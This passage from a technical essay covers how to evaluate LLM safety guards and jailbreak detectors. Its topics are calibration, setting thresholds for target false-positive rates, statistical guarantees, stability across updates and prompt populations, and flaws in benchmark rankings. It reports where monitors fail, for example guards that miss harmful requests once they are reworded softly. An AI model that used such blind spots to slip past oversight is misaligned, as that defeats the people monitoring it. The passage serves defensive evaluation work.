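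A temperature fitted on one dataset may help little on others. When Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, the first Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but its average over the seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For the other five guards that classify prompts, the average changed by less than one percentage point. Another method, which corrects for the verdict that a guard gives to a blank prompt, needs no labelled data. It lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

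### Ranking, the default threshold and calibration are separate

*Safety Reconstructed* introduces a guard, LLaDA-Guard, that derives its score differently. It hides some of the words in a prompt and predicts them twice, once given the label "safe" and once given the label "unsafe". The score depends on how much better the prediction is with the "unsafe" label. The formula that turns this into a probability assumes that half of all prompts are harmful, so the probabilities would need the same correction for prevalence in real traffic.

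The paper reports AUPRC, F1 and ECE, shown here as averages multiplied by 100. AUPRC and F1 cover six datasets, and ECE also covers a set of harmless prompts.

| Guard | AUPRC (higher is better) | F1 at t = 0.5 (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 13.84 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 10.91 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 8.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 9.51 |

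Qwen3Guard ranks prompts and replies best, but LLaDA-Guard has a higher F1 at the default threshold and a much lower ECE. Llama Guard 3 ranks prompts and replies worst of the four but has the second-lowest ECE.

The F1 gap partly reflects the choice of threshold. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B had an AUPRC of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.69 at t = 0.5, compared with 0.78 for LLaDA-Guard. If Qwen3Guard's F1 never exceeded 0.69, its AUPRC could be at most about 0.84, so some other threshold must give an F1 of at least about 0.75. An operator with suitable labelled data for setting thresholds should compare the guards at thresholds chosen for each, and the guard that ranks prompts better may then have the higher F1. The F1 at 0.5 is more relevant to someone who has no labelled data and must use the default.

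### How far a threshold can miss its target

An operator who wants an FPR of 1% and has 200 benign prompts would naturally set the threshold at the second-highest benign score, so that it flags 2 of the 200. But the FPR on the benign traffic the service will receive may be quite different, because that score depends on which 200 prompts were in the set.

The size of this error has an exact formula. If t is the k-th highest of n independent benign scores, and ties are impossible, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution:

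FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The true FPR at the k-th highest of n scores follows a Beta distribution with mean k / (n + 1) and, when the FPR is low, a standard deviation of about √k / (n + 1). *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) traces this result to statistics from the 1940s. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which sets thresholds for detecting text that a language model has memorised, gives a step-by-step proof. Whatever the shape of the score distribution, the true FPRs at the n scores behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold at the k-th highest score has the k-th smallest of these FPRs, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution.

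The table gives the spread for a 1% target. The last column shows the Gaussian classifier's recall at the two ends of the FPR range.

| Benign prompts (n) | Rank of t (k) | Standard deviation of FPR | Middle 90% of FPRs | Recall over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.70 points | 0.18% to 2.35% | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 points | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.14 points | 0.78% to 1.24% | 0.34 to 0.40 |

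If two teams each use 200 benign prompts to set a threshold for the same guard, they could easily end up with recalls of 0.2 and 0.5, even if both follow the same procedure without a mistake.

The relative error depends mainly on k, the number of benign prompts at or above the threshold, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. A set large enough for a 1% target can therefore be too small for a 0.1% target. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* works through an example with 5,000 examples and a 0.1% target, where k is 5. The true FPR exceeds the target in 44% of samples, and its 95% upper confidence bound is 0.18%.

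A few wrong labels can distort the threshold even more, since a mislabelled harmful prompt is likely to be among the highest "benign" scores. In the same paper, 12 of the 5,000 examples that were supposed to be new to the model were actually in its training data. Removing them lowered the threshold, and at the strictest setting the estimated share of memorised text, after subtracting the expected false positives, rose from 0.44% to 3.06%. Reading the top-scoring benign prompts by hand is a quick way to check for such errors.

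Tied scores are harmless well below the threshold, but a large block of benign prompts tied at the threshold can push the FPR far past the target. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and it gave only 11 different values. They chose a threshold for an FPR of 1% using 1,705 legitimate emails, but the FPR on the test emails was 4.0%. Sampling error can hardly explain this, because its standard deviation would be about 0.24 percentage points, so a large block of tied scores is the likelier cause. Temperature scaling with a newly chosen threshold gave the same decisions, as the theory predicts.

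Bista and colleagues then used a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails and a stricter rule that counts tied scores against the threshold. The FPR fell to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which gave 10 distinct scores, the stricter rule cut recall from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the next available threshold had an FPR of only 0.1%. Averaging three samples of GPT-4o's score produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall under the stricter rule to 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%. These results are for phishing and spam, but any guard with few distinct scores would have the same problem.

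### Recall from few harmful prompts

Benign prompts are usually easy to collect, but harmful ones are scarcer, particularly for a new kind of attack, so measured recall can be very uncertain. If a guard catches 27 of 30 harmful prompts, its measured recall is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 0.98. If it catches 270 of 300, the interval narrows to between 0.86 and 0.93. These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, based on the exact binomial distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for the error rate among answers that a model is confident enough to give.

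Catching every prompt in a small set is also limited evidence of high recall. *Reflex-Guard* caught all 60 DrAttack prompts at t = 0.03. If the researchers had fixed that threshold in advance, the result would show with 95% confidence that recall on such prompts is at least 0.95. That bound doesn't hold if they chose the threshold because it caught those same 60 prompts, and they would then need new prompts to measure recall.

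The guard's measured recall is uncertain both because the test set is limited and because the threshold was chosen from limited data. An interval computed from the test prompts treats the threshold as fixed, so it doesn't cover how recall would have changed if the operator had set the threshold on a different set of prompts.

### A stricter threshold with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) distinguish two guarantees an operator can give about false alarms in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. The weaker guarantee is that the FPR will be at or below the target on average over all the threshold-setting sets the operator might have drawn. Choosing the k-th highest benign score with k / (n + 1) at or below the target achieves this, and the stricter rule in *ConformalGuard* provides the same guarantee. The stronger guarantee is that the FPR will be at or below the target for,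 say, 95% of those sets, which requires a higher threshold and usually more data.

*Neyman–Pearson classification* provides the stronger guarantee. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) first test the obvious method, which is to choose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. They applied it to 1,000 datasets simulated from the two Gaussian distributions used above, and only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

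Their method uses the exact distribution of the FPR. The true FPR at the k-th highest benign score exceeds a limit α with probability

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

This is the chance that n benign prompts include fewer than k from the top-scoring fraction α of all benign traffic. The operator chooses a tolerated risk δ and takes the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. When scores tie, the formula gives an upper bound for a filter that flags only scores strictly above the threshold. If the filter also flags scores equal to the threshold, the operator must therefore raise the threshold slightly to exclude them.

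The highest score among n benign prompts can serve as the threshold only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, where α is the limit on the false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. At a risk of 5%, this requires at least 59 benign prompts for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer prompts, no observed score can serve as the threshold. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies a similar rule to AI agents, sets the threshold to infinity in this case, so the system never raises an alarm.

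The table shows how much recall the Gaussian classifier loses to the guarantee when the FPR limit is 1% and the risk is 5%. At an FPR of exactly 1%, its recall is 0.37.

| Benign prompts (n) | Rank of t for 1% on average | Rank of t with the guarantee | Average FPR with the guarantee | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 3rd highest | highest | 0.33% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 0.50% | 0.28 |
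| 5,000 | 50th highest | 39th highest | 0.78% | 0.34 |

The guarantee lowers recall by about 13 points with 299 benign prompts and by about 3 points with 5,000. Labelling more benign prompts therefore improves recall without changing the guard. A guard with a flatter ROC curve near a 1% false-positive rate would lose less recall.

The exact formula is much more useful here than general-purpose bounds. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) to the target FPR. With 5,000 safe prompts and a 5% risk that the bound fails, that adds 1.9 points, so a threshold aimed at 1% is only guaranteed to keep the FPR below about 2.9%. The paper also warns that controlling false positives doesn't limit how many unsafe prompts the detector misses.

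Schirmer and colleagues saw this limitation when they used Llama Guard's scores to monitor conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Thresholds with either guarantee kept false alarms within the target, but the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations at every setting. On another dataset, monitors using a classifier trained for that task caught nearly all the unsafe conversations.

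The method of Tong and colleagues can protect recall instead if the operator swaps the harmful and benign groups. With 59 harmful prompts, setting t at their lowest score guarantees a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, provided that future harmful prompts come from the same distribution. For the Gaussian classifier, this threshold would typically give an FPR of about 55%. An operator who knew the score distributions exactly could reach 95% recall with an FPR of 36%.

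## What a stable operating point is and why to test for it

A guarantee on the FPR applies to one classifier and one population of prompts, and both can change after deployment. A *stable operating point* is one whose recall and FPR stay within a stated tolerance under a stated change. For example, an operator might require that when the developer releases a new version of the classifier, recall fall by no more than 5 points and the FPR stay between 0.5% and 2%.

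Shire and Kim count a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its FPR. A ratio suits low rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 percentage points but triples the number of false alarms. But a rise from 1% to 1.9% would not count as damage under this rule, which also doesn't cover recall. For attacks aimed at one harm category, Shire and Kim use a separate rule based on a fall in recall of at least 10 points.

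### Five kinds of stability

People use "stable" for at least five different properties of a classifier.

| Kind of stability | What changes | What should stay nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Across thresholds | The threshold moves within a band around the chosen value | Recall |
| Across samples | The evaluator draws other prompts from the same population | Recall and FPR |
| Across populations | The prompts come from other users, topics or languages | Recall and FPR |
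| Across updates | The developer replaces the guard, or the model that a probe reads | Recall and FPR |
| Of a ranking | The threshold or FPR moves within the range of interest | Which of two classifiers is better |

A classifier can have one of these and lack another. In the 20-prompt example, recall stays at 0.60 at every threshold from 0.46 to 0.61. But catching 6 of 10 harmful prompts gives a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.88, so another ten harmful prompts from the same population could give a very different recall.

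One of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested was stable across samples but not across populations. They set its threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on curated harmless prompts, and the FPR stayed close to 5% on other prompts from the same collection. Thresholds set this way gave an FPR above the target on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

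A high AUROC doesn't ensure any of the five. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screen for genetic designs. One part of it, a gate that scores sequences, has an AUROC of 0.988. The gate's recall was 0.72 at an FPR of 1% and 0.92 at about 1.5%. The test had only 362 harmless records, so the two settings differ by one or two false positives. A slightly different sample of harmless records could have moved the reported recall by 20 points.

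### The argument for testing a band of thresholds

Most evaluations report recall at a single threshold. The case for testing a band around it has three premises:

1. The threshold in use is never exactly the one tested, or the same threshold has a different effect in use.
2. A result at one threshold says nothing about neighbouring thresholds.
3. If recall varies widely over the thresholds that could plausibly apply, the reported recall is a poor guide to recall in use.

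An operator can often copy a threshold exactly from the test to the live service, but a threshold set from limited data can easily miss its target false positive rate (FPR). Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the prompts. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* reports that rewording a classifier's instructions shifts its scores. OpenAI has warned in its moderation guide that rules based on its moderation scores may need recalibrating, because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

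Running the same model on different software can change some of its decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares this effect with that of *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. For one of its two models, the reference version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for at least 86% of the changed decisions in every 8-bit and 4-bit version. In one 4-bit version, decisions changed on only 11 of the 18,125 questions with at least 90% confidence. Decisions were most likely to change when no answer had a clear lead. For a filter with a threshold of 0.99, the decisions most likely to change would instead be those on prompts that score close to 0.99.

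*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), a study of networks with many of their weights removed, gives a general relation: when scores change slightly, the share of decisions that flip is roughly proportional to the size of the change. That share is largest when many inputs score near the threshold, so recall is most exposed to noise at the thresholds where it falls fastest. The paper also proves that a network can keep the same most likely label for every input and still reverse any chosen share of the decisions made at another threshold. An update can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still change which prompts a filter blocks.

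The second premise is too strong as stated, because recall can't rise when the threshold rises. If recall is 0.90 at t = 0.5, it is at most 0.90 at every higher threshold and at least 0.90 at every lower one. But it could still fall to zero at t = 0.51. A second measurement limits how much recall can vary between the two thresholds. If recall is 0.92 at t = 0.4 and 0.88 at t = 0.6, it stays within that range at every threshold in between on that test set.

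Whether recall varies enough to matter depends on the guard. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026) compares an original guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, with several fine-tuned versions. Version D was fine-tuned on harmful and harmless requests, each written in three degrees of directness. Version H's training added harmless requests that contain alarming words, and a penalty for changing the original scores of harmless prompts. Sripad Karne reset each version's threshold six times, once for each of six false positive rates on the same 10,000 WildChat prompts. The table shows recall on 105 indirectly worded harmful requests that the monitored chatbot had answered.

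| FPR | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Version D | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Version H | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Suppose an operator aims for an FPR of 1% but can only be confident of getting between 0.5% and 2%. Over that range, the original guard's recall varies from 0.08 to 0.45, so the 0.24 reported at 1% is almost useless for predicting the recall the operator will get. Version H's recall varies from 0.82 to 0.90, so its reported 0.88 is a fairly good prediction.

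A band this wide is realistic, because thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne also collected 344 requests that the chatbot refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The original guard missed 245 of them at its WildChat threshold and 330 at a threshold that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Four objections

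*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) objects, on the basis of decision theory, that only the deployed threshold matters. Once an operator has put a value on each kind of correct and incorrect decision, one false positive rate gives the highest expected value, and performance at any other rate is irrelevant. An operator who is unsure of the values should average the possible ones and still choose a single threshold. Modest errors in the values also have little effect. In a simulation where the values ranged from 0 to 1 and had errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 4% of pairs of classifiers were ranked in the wrong order, compared with 8.7% when ranking by accuracy.

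This is a good argument against AUROC, which averages over many FPRs that no operator would use. It is a weaker argument against testing a narrow band, because it assumes that the operator knows what error rates the filter will have. The simulation was built on the same assumption, with fixed error rates for each classifier. If a filter set for an FPR of 1% could end up between 0.5% and 2%, its expected cost depends on its recall throughout that range. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, add that costs and prevalence are seldom known precisely and often change. They call a system built around a single "best" classifier brittle, because another classifier may be best once the FPR limit changes.

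**The threshold's scale is arbitrary.** Rescaling the scores changes which prompts fall within a band such as t ± 0.05, so an evaluator comparing two guards should state the band in FPR, measured on the same benign prompts. For a single guard, a band in logits can also be useful. For example, if a software change moves most logit gaps by less than 0.2, the operator can test what happens when the threshold moves by 0.2.

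**Saturated scores look consistent.** A saturated guard can have a flat recall curve while flagging many benign prompts, so the evaluator should report the FPR beside recall. Reporting both doesn't reveal every problem. In Karne's results, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a reasoning guard from OpenAI, gave scores so close to 1 that flagging 1% of WildChat required a threshold within 0.00000001 of 1. At that threshold, numerical noise changed the verdict on 17% to 25% of requests between runs. A plot of recall from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9 would not show this instability, but a band stated in FPR would lead the evaluator to it.

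**Recall should respond to the threshold.** Otherwise the operator can't tune the classifier, a problem that *SEA-SafeguardBench* reports for Gemma-3-it 27B. An operator wants recall to change little when the threshold shifts slightly by accident, but substantially when they move it far on purpose. A guard can do both. Version H's recall changes by only 8 points between FPRs of 0.5% and 2%, while tightening the FPR from 5% to 0.1% removes 98% of the false positives and lowers recall by 36 points. A stability test should therefore cover only the range that accidental changes could plausibly reach.

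### What a ranking at default settings measures

When each guard uses its own default threshold, a ranking by recall reflects both how well each guard separates harmful prompts from benign ones and where its developer set the threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that two classifiers can have identical curves and still differ in accuracy or F1. They could also differ greatly in recall at their default thresholds.

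*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards at default settings on 79,331 prompts and ranked them by recall. Qwen Guard came first, with 84.0%. It can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered the guard's recall to 46.8% and moved it from first place to tenth.

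The FPRs follow from the paper's recall, precision and prompt counts.

| Guard | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| Qwen Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7% |

The winner flagged almost half of the safe prompts. An operator who switched at random between Qwen Guard's two settings to reach Nemotron's FPR of 31% would get a recall of about 70%, compared with Nemotron's 77%. Qwen Guard's full score might do better than random switching, but its first place is no evidence that it detects harm better than Nemotron. (The paper's plotted error counts imply an FPR of 39% for Nemotron, which would make the two about equal. The precision and accuracy in its tables both imply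 31%.)

Some of the differences do reflect ability. At an FPR of about 7%, Qwen Guard caught nearly twice as many harmful prompts as GPT-OSS Safeguard. It also had higher recall and a lower FPR than ShieldGemma. The measured FPRs may be overestimates for all the guards, because every safe prompt came from a collection that the researchers labelled with an automatic toxicity score, and some prompts just under the cut-off could reasonably count as unsafe.

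Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger guards aren't safer, but they suggest that developers may give larger models more conservative thresholds. If that explains the result, comparing recall at default settings can't establish whether size helps. Their "threshold sensitivity analysis" can't establish this either, because it tests the labels by varying the toxicity score above which a prompt counts as harmful, and leaves each guard's own threshold unchanged.

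Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, also reduces each guard's output to a safe-or-unsafe verdict. It reports recall beside specificity, the share of safe prompts that pass, so readers can see when a guard gains recall by flagging more safe prompts. But they can't compare two guards at the same FPR, because each has only one operating point.

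### Rankings across a sweep

A ranking is most convincing when one classifier is better at every setting of interest. In Karne's sweep, versions D and H both beat the original guard at every FPR from 0.1% to 10%, so any operator in that range who cares about such requests should prefer either to the original. However, H has higher recall than D at 0.1% FPR (0.60 against 0.47) and lower recall at 2% (0.90 against 0.95). *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* notes that crossing curves like these are more common in practice than one curve staying above another throughout.

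The evidence for this crossing is modest. The difference at 2% is about five requests out of 105. At 1%, recall is 0.889 for D and 0.876 for H, with nearly the same 95% intervals (0.83 to 0.94 and 0.81 to 0.93). The gap is larger at 0.1%, but only ten benign prompts determine each threshold there. On 24 other harmful benchmarks, H again has higher recall at 0.1%, and D has higher recall at every higher rate. This gives the crossing some support, but both comparisons use the same thresholds, so a threshold skewed by chance would affect both.

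The two versions also differ in which benign prompts they flag. When both flagged 1% of WildChat, D flagged 9.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and H flagged 4.8%. A service whose users often ask innocent questions in alarming words might therefore choose H even where D has slightly higher recall.

Karne also swept seven monitors that had no such fine-tuning, including two probes and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how many of the 344 reworded requests each monitor missed.

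| Monitor | Missed at 0.1% FPR | Missed at 1% FPR | Missed at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 170 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 |

Qwen3Guard ranks last at 0.1% FPR and second at 10%, while Latent Guard falls from second to sixth. The best monitor at 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard, is fifth at 10%, partly because its saturated scores limited its actual FPR to at most 7.2%. WildGuard's rank is more stable, since it beats five of the other six monitors at all six FPRs in the full sweep and loses to gpt-oss-safeguard only at 1% and 2%.

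Provost and Fawcett suggest keeping every classifier that could be best for some combination of prevalence and weighting of the two types of error. On a ROC plot, the curves of these classifiers touch the *convex hull*, the outline a string would make if stretched over the tops of all the curves. The operator can then choose among them when the weighting becomes clearer. For the three versions of Qwen3Guard, this would mean dropping the original and keeping both D and H.

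*BioFirewall* describes a tradeoff in choosing the FPR at which to compare classifiers. The estimates are precise at a high FPR, but most good classifiers catch nearly every harmful prompt there. The classifiers differ more at a low FPR, where the estimates are noisy.

### An inconsistency score for harm categories

A guard's recall may vary widely across types of harm even when its overall recall is steady. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, had an overall recall of 60% but caught 92% of profanity and only 19% of violent content.

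Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, proposed a way to measure such differences over a band of thresholds. Their subject was image retrieval, in which a system returns the images whose distance from a query image is below a threshold. A distance that works well for coats can return many wrong images for T-shirts. Their *Operating-Point-Inconsistency Score* (OPIS) starts from a utility for each class:

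U = 2 × specificity × recall / (specificity + recall)

where specificity is 1 − FPR. (A weight can make one of the two rates count for more.) With K classes, and a band of thresholds from t_min to t_max, the score is

OPIS = Σₖ ∫ (Uₖ(t) − Ū(t))² dt / (K × (t_max − t_min))

Here Uₖ is the utility for class k, Ū is the average utility, and the integral runs over the band. OPIS is the average squared distance between a class's utility and the overall average. It is zero if all classes have the same utility at every threshold in the band. Zhang and colleagues derive the band from limits on the false-accept rate, which is the FPR in image matching. They found that among systems that were already accurate, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent.

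To adapt OPIS to a harmful-prompt classifier, an evaluator can replace the image classes with harm categories. Averaging over a few FPRs is also better than averaging over t, because rescaling the scores would change an average over t. An example could use two invented guards and two harm categories of equal size, with the same benign prompts for both categories.

| FPR | Guard P, weapons | Guard P, fraud | Guard Q, weapons | Guard Q, fraud |
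|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

At an FPR of 0.5%, specificity is 0.995, so guard Q's utility is 0.945 for weapons and 0.749 for fraud. Their mean is 0.847, and each is 0.098 away from it. The same calculation gives distances of 0.067 at 1% and 0.039 at 2%. OPIS is the average of the squares:

(0.098² + 0.067² + 0.039²) / 3 = 0.0052

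The square root, 0.072, is easier to interpret, because it is the typical distance between a category's utility and the average.

Guard P has an OPIS of zero, although its recall falls by 40 points as the FPR is lowered from 2% to 0.5%. The score compares categories with one another at the same setting, so it does not detect a drop in recall that they all share. An evaluator should also report the change in recall over the band.

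Small categories also inflate OPIS. If a guard truly caught 70% of prompts in both categories at an FPR of 1%, and each category had only 30 test prompts, chance alone would produce an average OPIS of about 0.0016 at that setting, almost a third of guard Q's score. Zhang and colleagues offer a variant that compares only the best and worst classes. It is useful for finding a category the guard often misses, but it is even more sensitive to chance.

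*Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security filter, uses a simpler measure. For each source of prompts, it finds the threshold that would give the target FPR, then reports the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the single threshold in use. This is easy to compute, but it covers only false positives and depends on the scale of the score. A spread of 0.005 would be negligible for one guard but large for another whose benign scores almost all lie below 0.01.

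### A test procedure

The following procedure tests stability across thresholds and estimates sampling uncertainty. Repeating it with new prompts or a new model version tests stability under those changes.

1. Choose the band and the tolerance before looking at the test results. For a target FPR of 1%, a band from 0.5% to 2% is a reasonable start, and a small threshold-setting set may justify a wider one. An evaluator who chooses the band afterwards can always find one in which the guard looks stable.

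2. Find the thresholds for the two ends and the target on the threshold-setting set, then freeze them. If the guard can't reach these FPRs because too many scores tie, report the nearest ones it can reach.

3. Run the guard on separate test prompts and count the errors directly at each frozen threshold, because interpolation gave wrong rates for all 21 classifiers in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. If the guard's scores vary between runs, repeat the run and report how many verdicts change.

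4. Report the worst recall, the worst FPR and the spread of each, by harm category. The worst recall is always at the strictest threshold and the worst FPR at the loosest, so the two ends of the band are enough. FPR by category requires benign prompts on the same topic, such as a nurse's question about overdoses for the self-harm category.

5. Give an interval for every figure. Resampling the threshold-setting prompts as well as the test prompts, and choosing the thresholds again each time, includes the uncertainty about where the thresholds should be. To compare two guards, use the same prompts for both and give an interval for the difference at each FPR.

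For guard Q, the report would give a worst recall of 0.60 and a spread of 20 points for fraud, and a worst recall of 0.90 and a spread of 4 points for weapons. Both numbers are necessary because a smaller spread isn't always better. In Karne's sweep, version D has a spread of 14 points between FPRs of 0.5% and 2%, and version H has 8. But their worst recalls are almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.82, and D's spread is wider only because its recall is higher at an FPR of 2%.

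The worst category's measured recall is usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a guard truly catches 90% of prompts in each of eight categories, and each category has 50 test prompts, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 84%. Retesting that category on new prompts shows whether the weakness is real.

The guard passes if the whole interval for each rate lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval for any rate lies outside it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs more prompts.

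## Whether a threshold holds on different prompts

A threshold chosen on one collection of prompts can fail on another in two ways. If the benign prompts differ, the FPR can drift from its target, and if the harmful prompts differ, recall can drift. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot that becomes popular with security researchers may receive many more harmless questions that its filter flags, while the filter still catches the same share of attacks. A new jailbreak template can cut recall without changing the FPR, so an operator who watches only the FPR would miss the drop.

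Both failures can occur even when a classifier ranks prompts well within each collection. For example, the first Gaussian classifier has an FPR of 1% at t = 2.33, but its scores might all be 1 higher on a second collection and 1 lower on a third.

| Collection | Mean benign score | Mean harmful score | AUROC | FPR at t = 2.33 | Recall at t = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to set the threshold | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1% | 0.37 |
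| All scores 1 higher | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 9.2% | 0.75 |
| All scores 1 lower | −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 0.09 |

AUROC compares the scores of harmful and benign prompts within the same collection, so it stays the same if all the scores rise or fall by the same amount. Such a shift does change how many prompts reach a fixed threshold.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found almost exactly this pattern with a probe that detects breaches of written rules in 20 areas of regulation. When they built the probe on one area and tested it on another, the average AUROC was 0.943, against 0.952 within a single area. But a threshold set for an FPR of 5% in one area gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of pairs of areas.

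Fomin tested a probe on each dataset after training it on all the others. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR was 0.4% on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and 17.4% on emails from Enron. Recall ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents. The best threshold for each dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

One likely cause is that the activations a probe uses also reflect the format and style of the text. A second classifier, trained on the same kind of activations, correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Fomin also found that the directions in the activations that identify the dataset partly overlap with the direction the probe uses to detect attacks. A prompt's score would then depend partly on whether it looks like an email, for example. On one of the datasets, though, the AUROC was only 0.655, so no threshold would have worked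 well there.

### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

The most detailed study of this problem is *Beyond AUROC*, in which Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious, and gives a high score to unusual patterns.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
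- HiddenDetect measures signals related to refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe, trained on MTK's reference prompts, classifies the activations at one layer.

They added a baseline that ignores the chatbot's internals and uses only *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

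For each combination, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. They then measured the false positive rate on 500 benign prompts that real users wrote, taken from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
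| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral kept its false positive rate within the 5% target. It was also the only one of the 20 combinations to do so on WildChat. Some of the others missed the target by too little to mean much, such as HiddenDetect on Llama-3, which had a rate of 5.2% on WildChat. With 200 prompts used to set the threshold, sampling error alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that.

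Two further checks suggest that the kind of prompt is the cause. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the result either.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the problem is that some of their benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble those references and get low scores, so a threshold that flags 5% of them is too low for prompts from other sources. An operator should therefore avoid setting a threshold on the same kind of benign prompts that the developer used to build the classifier. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity baseline has no reference prompts and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%.

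### Low recall after resetting the threshold

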